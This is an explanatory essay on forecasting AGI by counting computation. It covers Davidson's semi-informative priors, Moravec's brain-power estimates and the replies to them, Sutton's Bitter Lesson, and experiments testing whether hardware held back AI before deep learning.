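# Computation as the measure of progress toward AGI, and its record since the 1950s

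## What it means to count computation instead of years

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers have pursued it since a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which most histories treat as the start of the field. Some forecasts of its arrival extrapolate from what current systems can do, and others draw on expert opinion. A third kind estimates how much more effort AGI may need from how much has already gone into it without success. That effort can be measured in calendar years, which are the simplest unit, in years of researchers' work, or in computation, meaning the arithmetic that computers have performed in the making of AI systems.

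*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 with each of these units in turn. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, dates the accompanying summary to March 25, 2021. By AGI, Davidson means a computer program, or a collection of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Each program in a collection could be narrow, as long as together they covered all the tasks at that price. A system that matched every expert but cost a hundred times the expert's wages would not count.

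### Compute, FLOP and MIPS

People in the field call the amount of computation "compute" and usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures a total, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a machine performs each second. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about ten years would perform roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is Davidson's figure for training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Older writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, give speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. MIPS convert to FLOP/s only roughly, because an instruction can be any step in a processor's program, including a fetch from memory.

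Training compute is the number of operations used to train one AI system, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it does its task well. It excludes the failed runs and small experiments that came before. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute ever used in AI research and development, but that total is harder to measure and forecast, so he used the largest training run to date as a proxy.

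### Forecasting without a theory of AI

Davidson uses what psychologists and forecasters call the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of comparable cases without a theory of how anyone will reach the goal. He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, giving the number of researchers, the compute in use, and the fact that AGI does not yet exist. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI by some later year. The person is allowed to know that ambitious research projects tend to take decades, but not what any AI system can do or how it works, and cannot use an estimate of how much compute AGI would require.

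An inside view starts from knowledge that the hermit lacks. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague. Cotra assumed that training compute is the main obstacle to very powerful AI, and used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much would be enough. The hermit's forecast also involves compute, but the hermit knows only how much people have used so far and that it has not been enough.

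### Laplace's rule and the idea of a trial

To turn a tally of failures into a probability, Davidson began with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century for a puzzle about the sunrise. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far. How probable is it that it will rise tomorrow? The bare frequency, N out of N, gives certainty, which is absurd after three days. Laplace assumed that each day carries the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before the first day, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of

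(N + 1) / (N + 2)

for the next one. After three sunrises that is 4/5, and after ten thousand it is 10,001/10,002. One can read the formula as the plain frequency with two imaginary observations added before the real ones, one success and one failure. Laplace himself pointed out that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than this. His rule suits a person without a theory, which is also the position of Davidson's hermit.

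Each year counts as one trial, which succeeds if someone builds AGI that year and otherwise fails. There were 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. That estimate falls a little after each further failure, and the chance that someone builds AGI within the 16 years to 2036 comes to about 20%.

Davidson does not believe the 20%, for two reasons. First, Laplace's rule gives even odds of success on the first trial, so at the time of the Dartmouth workshop it would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Those probabilities are too high for a highly ambitious research project. Second, the ten-year figure depends on the length chosen for a trial, even though the project stays the same. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

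His remedy keeps the trials but makes four of the rule's fixed quantities adjustable. The trial definition is the amount of additional effort that counts as one attempt. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. The number of virtual successes, which generalizes Laplace's imaginary sunrise, determines how slowly the forecaster lowers that chance as failures accumulate. The start-time is the date, or the level of compute, from which failures count as evidence.

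Epoch AI illustrates the effect of virtual successes with a first-trial probability of 1/100. A hundred failures cut the estimate for the next trial to 1/200 if there is one virtual success, and to 1/110 if there are ten. Davidson mostly uses one. The first-trial probability affects the answer much more than the number of virtual successes does. He sets it by asking how often comparable efforts have succeeded, such as attempts by established scientific fields to build an ambitious but feasible technology. For calendar years he favors values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. (The 4% that Epoch AI's explainer gives as his best guess is the resulting probability of AGI by 2036.) Because the forecaster now chooses the first-trial probability to suit the size of the trial, dividing years into months no longer changes the answer.

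If the hermit starts with an annual chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure reduce it only to 1/364. He thought AGI was hard from the beginning, so the failures don't surprise him much. Davidson concludes that people who put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% or less cannot base that estimate on the record of failure, because most of their scepticism has to come from a belief that the task was enormously hard to begin with.

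Davidson's simple model treats research as a series of identical lottery draws. He accepts that real research is different, since AGI presumably needs many steps that build on earlier ones, and there was no chance of reaching it in 1957. He also tried models in which several steps must happen in sequence. After a few decades, their probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because they also leave the number of remaining steps uncertain. He examined only a few such models, and someone with good reason to think that many independent steps remain would get a much lower probability.

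### Sixty-four years, or fifty-nine doublings

Counting the years since 1956 gives the same weight to a year when a handful of people worked on very slow computers as to a year when thousands worked with data centers. If compute drives progress in AI, it is better to measure how much the compute used in the largest training run has grown.

Davidson assumes that the count begins in 1956 with one dollar's worth of compute at that year's prices. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, so the amount a dollar could buy had doubled about 36.5 times. Spending on the largest run had risen from the assumed dollar to roughly $4.6 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-3, which is about 22 more doublings. The compute used in the largest run therefore doubled about 59 times in 64 years, or once every thirteen months on average.

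The two totals are close by coincidence. Unlike years, doublings of computation don't come at a fixed rate. They come faster when prices fall faster or budgets grow faster, and Davidson notes that spending on the largest runs rose by more than a factor of ten every two years between 2012 and 2018. He expects the price of compute to fall by another factor of 100 from 2020 to 2036. If the largest run by then costs $100 million, his cautious assumption, those 16 years contain about 11 doublings. If it costs $100 billion, they contain about 21.

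The count starts at one dollar because it measures proportional increases, and any spending at all is an infinite increase on zero. Starting from $10 or $100 instead would raise the probability of AGI by 2036 by only one or two percentage points. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest run, which is about a seventieth of a doubling. The size of this step doesn't matter, because a smaller step has a smaller chance of success, just as a month has a smaller chance than a year.

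A trial is a proportional increase in computation rather than a fixed amount, such as 10²⁰ FLOP, because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of computation that AGI would need. As biological reference points, Davidson takes 10²⁴ FLOP for one human brain up to the age of thirty and 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's figure, for animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution. The two differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. With one virtual success, fixed steps put about 80% of the initial probability within a factor of ten either side of the forecaster's median guess, which assumes that the forecaster already knows roughly how much computation AGI needs. Proportional steps spread the probability over many orders of magnitude.

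Counting computation instead of years also assumes that doubling a trivial computation in the 1950s had the same underlying chance of producing AGI as doubling GPT-3's computation. Davidson defends this with the impression that successive doublings bring similar amounts of qualitative progress. That may be true of recent decades, but it is hard to believe of the earliest ones. A forecaster who rejects it for those decades can choose a later start-time, which excludes the early failures from the count.

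### Three answers from one method

With trials defined in each of the three ways, Davidson's probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036 come out as follows.

| Unit of effort | One trial | Central estimate | Preferred range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | One year | 4% | 1–10% |
| Researcher-years | A 1% increase in all researcher-years so far | 8% | 2–15% |
| Compute | A 1% increase in the largest training run so far | 15% | 2–25% |

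The same method, applied to the same absence of AGI, gives a probability almost four times as high when it counts compute instead of years. Falling prices and rising budgets, which pack many trials into the years before 2036, explain only part of this gap, though Davidson considers them the main cause. On his cautious assumption about spending, those years add 11 doublings of compute to the previous 59, an increase of 19%, while the calendar adds 16 years to 64, an increase of 25%. Compute therefore grows by a smaller proportion than time does but still gives the higher estimate, so the difference must come from the other inputs. The first-trial probability is larger for a doubling of compute than for a year. The 15% estimate for compute also puts half its weight on a late start-time, which excludes most of the past failures, while the estimates for years and researcher-years both start in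 1956.

These results date from 2021 and assume that GPT-3 was the largest training run so far and that AGI was possible in any year after 2020. When Davidson combined the three units, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, he got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He calculated that this would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI. Anyone using the method now has to add the later failures and replace his guesses about spending with what developers have since spent.

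The first step is to ask whether compute drives progress in AI at all, because if it doesn't, counting its doublings does not measure progress toward AGI. The next is to build a series, which for the early decades means reconstructing it from scattered records of machines and prices. The series can track the largest single run, all the compute used for research, or the compute a dollar buys. The analyst then defines a trial, which converts growth into a number of attempts, and sets the remaining inputs. Of these, the first-trial probability has the most influence and the least evidence behind it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result relies on the inside view. Davidson's own 15% needs this check because it draws on estimates of the brain's computing power, which the hermit of 1956 was not supposed to have.

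## The argument that computation drives AI, from Moravec to Sutton

The case for measuring AI progress by computation starts from the belief that AI advances when its researchers get faster computers. Its defenders have meant three different things by this. The first is that humanlike intelligence needs a large amount of computation, whatever else it needs. The second is that computation determines the pace of progress, so researchers find the right programs fairly soon after machines become fast enough. The third is that a tenfold increase in computation produces roughly the same amount of progress at any stage of the field. Davidson's doublings make sense as a unit only if the third claim is true, but the best-known arguments mostly support the first two.

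### Moravec and McCarthy in 1976

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of camera images. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his mainframe, a PDP-10, was hopelessly slow even for this. His adviser, John McCarthy, who had helped to organize the Dartmouth workshop, thought that existing computers were fast enough. McCarthy believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

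In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that the PDP-10 computer fell short of the human nervous system by a factor of about a million. For vision, he started from the eye taking in about ten images a second, each of roughly a million points. He guessed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations to every image, such as comparing each point with its surroundings. The brain would then perform 10,000 of these operations a second, while the PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one. He reduced the resulting ratio of 1.6 million to 100,000 because a program can skip parts of a picture. The factor of about a million came from a cruder comparison for the whole brain. He treated each of its 40 billion neurons as a switch that can flip a thousand times a second, and compared the resulting flow of information with the most that a PDP-10 could generate.

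Moravec argued that ample computing power would let researchers make progress on AI even with imperfect designs, though he did not think fast hardware would become intelligent by itself. Octopuses, birds and mammals evolved their intelligence largely independently, which suggested to him that intelligence is not so difficult to construct. He compared AI with flight. Inventors with weak engines failed however clever their wings were, but with enough power "a shingle will fly", and designers could then improve the wing by learning from bad airplanes. Similarly, researchers with fast computers could try out rival schemes instead of hunting for shortcuts that might not exist.

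McCarthy replied the same month, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he believed that existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. He also used Moravec's arithmetic to argue that if Moravec lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate machine vision in slow motion. If a thousand operations of 160 seconds each are enough to process an image fully, a PDP-10 could do it in a little under two days, and a newer model in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

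This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the programs already exist. It weakens the comparison with flight less, because a researcher who waits two days for each picture can't try many ideas. On this reading, computation helps AI mainly by letting researchers run more experiments, so the relevant quantity is all the computation they use, not just the amount one program uses. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

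In *What Is Artificial Intelligence* (2007), McCarthy still held that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most researchers thought AI needed new fundamental ideas, and so nobody could predict when it would reach human level. When a program needed a great deal of computation to match a person, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand the task. On this view, sixty years of rising computation are partly a record of ignorance. Moravec had already disputed the claim that existing hardware was sufficient. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he wrote that the claim could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

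### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's best-known estimate replaced the guess about the visual brain with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is unusually well understood, and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, reasoned that the retina reports edges and movement at about a million places, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina is therefore worth

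1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of its tissue does as much computation per unit of volume as the retina, matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Davidson's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a brain's first thirty years averages about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times higher.

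Moravec's figure allows each neuron only a thousand instructions a second, which he accepted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating the hardware needed to run very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, so his estimate assumes that such programs will be available.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and counted the result as support for his estimate. But he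 had no separate measurement of that fraction, so he could have explained a ratio of one to three hundred just as easily.

The journal that published his paper also printed an exchange with readers, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in which Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a poor sample of the brain. The retina is flat, highly optimized and much the same throughout, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more. Sandberg also thought that Moravec should have scaled by the number of neurons. He wrote that Moravec's number might be too small, but this correction lowers the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He also made a separate estimate from the connections between columns of cortical cells. Assuming about 10¹⁴ links, each carrying 100 signals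 a second, and one instruction per signal, he got 10 billion MIPS.

Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size and should maximize computation per unit of volume. In the 1980s he had scaled by neuron count himself and got 10 million MIPS. He agreed that the retina is not typical. It may do more computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, since vision matters so much, or less, since it has to be transparent. He rejected counting signals because the same number of signals can do different amounts of useful computation, depending on the wiring.

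None of these arguments settles the figure, and Sandberg's two routes give figures that differ by up to a factor of 10,000. This difference matters less for a hardware forecast than its size suggests, because it amounts to about 13 doublings. Those would take 13 years at the yearly doubling that Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or 27 years at the older rate of one every two years.

### A ladder of vision tasks

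The brain estimate gives an amount of computation that might be enough for AGI. Moravec's evidence that more computation had already brought more ability came from thirty years of computer vision.

| Computing power | What a program can do in real time | Moravec's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot | Simple feature tracking |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex gray patches | Cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
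| 100 MIPS | Follow a road | Long drives by the Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse picture of surrounding space | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find solid objects in clutter | Robots picking parts from a bin |

Each rung has ten times the computing power of the one below and a recognizably harder task, which is roughly what the claim about proportions predicts. But there are only five rungs, all from one field, and Moravec chose the tasks. Programs had also already done the top rung's task, finding objects in clutter, on 10 MIPS machines in about an hour. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take less than four seconds. Here the extra power made an existing method faster, as in McCarthy's slow-motion test.

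Moravec noticed that methods change as computing power grows. With 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best programs are carefully crafted by hand. At around 100 MIPS, a program weighs so many possibilities that learning from examples sets its parameters better than a programmer can. Programs for reading printed text followed this pattern. Good ones appeared at about 10 MIPS and used hand-designed detectors for the parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from samples appeared above 100 MIPS. This observation is more interesting than the brain estimate and closer to what Sutton argued twenty years later.

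In the same paper Moravec blamed the field's slow progress from 1960 to 1990 on computers that had stayed at about 1 MIPS. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, if computing power drives progress, the policy should not be to dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec called computing power the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, but accepted that a sudden large increase would expose other bottlenecks and that progress would not rise in proportion.

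Moravec then sketched a model in which a researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year, the computer starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computation halves every year, and AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with basic machines get enough power in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the money on hardware brings this forward to year 17, and ten researchers with $10 million machines get there in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error by then. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model still needed a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. Davidson's compute count treats increases in computation as the chances of success and leaves out the researchers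 who have to use it.

### Moravec's forecasts and what happened

Moravec dated his predictions, so it is possible to compare them with events. The middle row comes from his book *Mind Children*.

| Forecast | Power needed to match a brain | Machine and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A million PDP-10s | About $1 million of processors by 1986 | Hardware thousands of times too expensive |
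| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Supercomputer early and under budget |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | A $1,000 computer before 2030 | Deadline still ahead |

Moravec's 1976 forecast relied on computation becoming a thousand times cheaper in a decade, so that the power of a small PDP-10 would cost about a dollar. By his later account, a 1 MIPS workstation still cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, since he had priced bare processors and memory in bulk, but adjusting for that would not close the gap.

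Moravec's 1988 forecast for hardware was much more accurate. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed over 10 trillion operations a second and cost about six million dollars. Nobody used it to build a humanlike mind, and Moravec noted that robotics researchers had no access to supercomputers of that class. He had also raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold by basing it on the brain's volume instead of its neuron count. His date for a cheap machine stayed at about 2030 because computer prices had begun to fall faster.

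A forecast about robots is a better test of the link between computing power and ability. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected computer power to grow a thousandfold in the next decade and to make reptile-like senses and movement possible. By his own figures, the power available to individual AI and robotics programs rose about 500-fold between 1990 and 1998. Yet in 1998 he told a reader that robots had not reached the level of a lizard and that he now expected them to do so by 2010. In 2004 his company's self-navigating vehicles ran on about a billion operations a second, which he equated with the brainpower of a guppy. Robots improved a great deal in those years, from failing to cross a room reliably to driving across the country, but their abilities still lagged behind his forecast even though computer power had grown roughly on schedule.

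The 2020 model GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If one treats Moravec's instructions as equivalent to FLOP, a computer running at 100 million MIPS, his estimate for one brain, would need about 95 years to do that much computation. GPT-3 was still not AGI, which shows that a match in raw operations guarantees little. This result does not refute Moravec, because he was estimating the power needed to run a finished mind with efficient software.

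### Does the hardware date the software?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), who has long written about the dangers of AI, turned that gap into a general objection. He invented a 1988 conversation between himself and Moravec, whose character projects strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's character agrees that AGI will come eventually, because brains show that the problem has a solution, but he denies that anyone can predict when by working out when computers will match a brain. He argues that a computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right program, and that a good enough method might need far less computation than the brain uses, and a poor one far more.

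Readers of the post replied that he had been unfair to Moravec. The 2010 date in *Mind Children* is for hardware in an expensive supercomputer, and a heading in the book places human equivalence forty years ahead, at about 2028. In the 1998 paper, Moravec also expected the hardware to come first. He predicted suitable computers in the 2020s but gave machines another half century to reach the last human strongholds, such as social interaction. He still treated cheap hardware as the main thing to wait for.

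Yudkowsky mainly criticized Ajeya Cotra's report, which compares training computation with the brain and with evolution. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner, so his objection does not support long timelines. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report does not make, including that its estimates of computation translate directly into an overall forecast. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but defended the method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive.

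That defense seems right to me as far as it goes, but it gives up the point that mattered to Moravec.

 

The objection applies only partly to Davidson's method, because his hermit never compares a computer with a brain. But if AGI depends on a discovery about software, a forecaster who counts doublings still has to explain why each one makes that discovery more likely.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years the most effective AI methods have been general ones that can use ever more computation. In his account, researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they improve a program by building in what people know about the task. This works for a while. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computation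 becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the handcrafted one.

His first case is chess. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when a program based on massive search defeated Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned to judge how good a position was by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defense research agency, built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. His fourth case is computer vision, where modern neural networks that learn their own features have replaced early programs that looked for edges and other features people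 had specified.

The vision example is awkward for Moravec, because his conversion from retina to MIPS relies on handcrafted edge detectors of this kind. Go is similarly awkward for McCarthy. In 2007 he thought Go programs were weak because nobody understood how people divide a position into parts, and he expected research to solve this problem. Programs later became strong through search and self-play, without anyone first having to explain how people divide a position.

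Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, but he gives no measurements, and his four cases are all successes. Wlodzislaw Duch, one of the readers who commented on Moravec's paper, pointed to the fifth-generation computer project as a counterexample. The project emphasized how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second, but it produced little. Duch considered speed one necessary condition among others. Sutton's account of speech recognition is compatible with this view, since he writes that cheap computation arrived and "a means was found to put it to good use". He does not say how long finding such a means should take.

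The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. Networks that label images succeed partly because people designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in the frame, and learning this from scratch would take orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and add knowledge to the training set by labeling it. When designers leave something out, the network can make absurd mistakes. Brooks gives the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error people avoid because they know stop signs are red.

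Sutton had already granted that vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, so he and Brooks differ on design mostly over how much weight to give them. Brooks also objected to the money and power that computation required. He wrote that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and that some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a chip was stretching from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20. He concluded that this was not a sustainable way to make progress. That prediction looked wrong at first, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 the following year. But if chips improve more slowly, more of each doubling in computation has to come from higher spending.

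Large language models such as GPT-3 fit Sutton's lesson only partly. They apply a general learning method to an enormous body of text and improve with more computation, as he would predict. But he wanted systems that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model that learns from human writing contains much of what people have discovered. Brooks's point about training sets also applies here, although most of the people who wrote the text did not intend it as training data. This matters to forecasters because developers can buy more computation but cannot double the stock of human writing at will.

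### What a count of doublings requires

| Author | Is computation necessary? | Does it set the pace? | Do equal proportional increases bring similar progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Existing machines were probably enough | No, ideas do | No such claim |
| Moravec | Yes | Yes, given enough researchers | His vision ladder suggests it |
| Sutton | Yes, for lasting advances | In the long run | No such claim |
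| Brooks | Does not dispute it | No, design and total cost matter too | No such claim |
| Davidson | Treats it as an important input | Assumes so when he counts compute | Assumes so, from an impression of recent progress |

If computation were merely necessary, it could double twenty times while researchers still lacked an essential idea, and those doublings would be almost useless for forecasting. If it also set the pace, faster growth would bring AGI sooner, but some doublings could still matter much more than others. Moravec's forecast is an example of the second case. He expected nothing humanlike until machines approached 100 million MIPS, so in his view the doublings of the 1950s, on computers with a fraction of 1 MIPS, had no chance of producing AGI. Davidson's count, by contrast, assigns them the same underlying chance as the latest ones.

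Equal progress at each step does not by itself make success equally likely at each step. Each step of a staircase gains the same height, but only the last one reaches the top. Someone with no idea how many steps there are, like Davidson's hermit, would give each step the same chance of being the last. A forecaster who accepts Moravec's brain estimate has a good idea of the number, and so should not spread the chances evenly.

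The evidence that AI progresses steadily with each doubling of computing power is therefore thinner than the fame of these arguments suggests. The most direct evidence is Moravec's ladder and the improvement of chess programs as they searched more, but Hanson suspected that both came from fields already known to be short of computing power.

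## Testing whether a shortage of computing power held back AI before deep learning

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about what AI lacked in the decades before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning became the dominant approach after a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Moravec thought computing power had been so scarce that more of anything else, including good ideas, would have helped little. If he was right, the existing ideas were already good enough, so old methods should succeed on new machines and new methods should gain little on old ones. McCarthy's view implies that both predictions should fail.

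Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of computing power. Rerunning an old method on a modern computer with modern data tests the data as well as the computer. Running a new method on an old computer leaves out the work of discovering the method. If a modern program plays good chess on a 1994 computer, then that computer was fast enough to run the program, but researchers who had only such computers might never have discovered it.

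### Old methods on new machines

Researchers often compare handwriting recognition programs on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 scanned digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Some of the first programs they tried were multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. More complicated methods did better, and most of the field switched to them. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether the plain networks had just been too small.

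They kept the old training procedure, backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts its strength. But they trained larger networks, and they used a graphics card, or GPU, which performs many simple operations at once and ran the training 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Their best network had five layers between input and output and 12.1 million adjustable weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The best published results until then were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated methods. An earlier plain network with one layer of 800 units had an error rate of 0.70%.

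Training the best network took 114.5 hours, just under five days. Without the graphics card, it would have taken about six months. On 1990s processors, which Cireşan and colleagues describe as at least 20 times slower still, it would have taken ten years. Larger networks generally did better, with the error rate falling from 0.49% to 0.35% as the number of weights rose from 1.3 million to 12.1 million. But a network with nine equal layers and 8.9 million weights did worse than one with 6.7 million, so the layout mattered too. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reached 0.31% by combining several plain networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

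The lead over the complicated methods is only four or five digits out of 10,000, which could be luck, since a count of about 35 errors normally varies by about six from chance alone. The more important result is that a method most researchers had abandoned matched its successors once it had enough computation.

Part of the method was newer, however. Before each pass through the training set, a program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 images, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice. Cireşan and colleagues credit these distortions with making a network of 12 million weights work on digits outside the training set. The most important distortion, an elastic warping that imitates the twitching of hand muscles, dated from 2003. Without the warped images, a plain network might have done much worse, even on the graphics card. But the warping itself took about 93 seconds of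 an ordinary processor's time per pass. Computing power therefore partly made up for a shortage of data in this experiment, which makes it hard to say which of the two had been missing.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their result supports this for reading digits, but that is a small problem, with ten possible answers and tiny grayscale images. Success on it doesn't show that the ideas of the 1980s were good enough for anything harder.

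### New methods on old machines

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read digits from handwritten postal codes, one of the earliest practical uses of backpropagation. The network had 9,760 weights, and training it on 7,291 images took three days on a Sun workstation. It misread 5% of the test images. In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it from the published description. The original images seem to be lost, so he used the same number of digits from the MNIST dataset, shrunk to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or about 4%.

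The rerun took 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. The extra speed alone didn't improve accuracy, and repeating the training more times helped little. Karpathy then added techniques adopted since 1989, one by one, and separately tried a larger training set.

| Version of the 1989 network | Digits misread, out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Original method, rerun | 82 |
| New formula for scoring errors | 87 |
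| Also a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Also training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Also simpler units, some switched off at random during training | 32 |
| Original method with 50,000 training images | 54 |
| All the new techniques with 50,000 images | 24 |

These results count against Moravec's second prediction. With the techniques of 2022 and no new data, LeCun's group could have cut its errors by about 60% on the machine it had. Training would have taken about 12 days instead of three, which was a feasible wait for a laboratory. Training on the larger set would have taken much longer. Karpathy's run with the original method made 100 passes through 50,000 images, about 30 times as much training as in 1989, so it would have taken three months on the Sun workstation.

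After these changes the gains stopped. Karpathy tried a miniature version of the vision transformer, a much newer design, and could not get it to match the old one at that size. He judged that several other well-known inventions since 1989 matter only in far larger networks, and that further improvement would have required a bigger network and therefore a more powerful computer. Some new ideas would have helped in 1989, so Moravec's prediction holds only for those that would have been useless until computers became more powerful.

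His case is stronger if one counts the computation used to find a technique. At three days a run, LeCun's workstation could complete about 120 experiments in a year, and Karpathy's laptop could do the same number in three hours. Many of the later techniques Karpathy applied to the 1989 network came from researchers who had enough computing power to try ideas and discard them.

Chess offers a longer record, with a standard measure of skill. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish, a leading modern program, running on a 486-DX4, a personal computer chip from 1994, would have played at Deep Blue's level. A sequel, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish 8's rating at about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the power of an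 ordinary 1997 personal computer. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was a little over 2,800. Hippke estimated that the better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

The 1994 machine in this comparison is somewhat idealized. In the discussion under *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke acknowledged that he gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had at the time. He also found that neural-network chess programs lose more strength on slow hardware than classical search programs do. Like Karpathy's transformer, they depend more on recent hardware than older methods do.

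A complete test would run an old program and a new one, each on both an old machine and a new one. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes such an experiment with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer championship, and a recent Stockfish. Programmers tune a program for the machines of its day, so if modern programs are better mainly because they suit bigger computers, most of their advantage should vanish on a small one. Hippke's figures suggest that a good deal of it remains. Old programs also play much better on modern hardware, so in chess better machines and better software each helped on their own.

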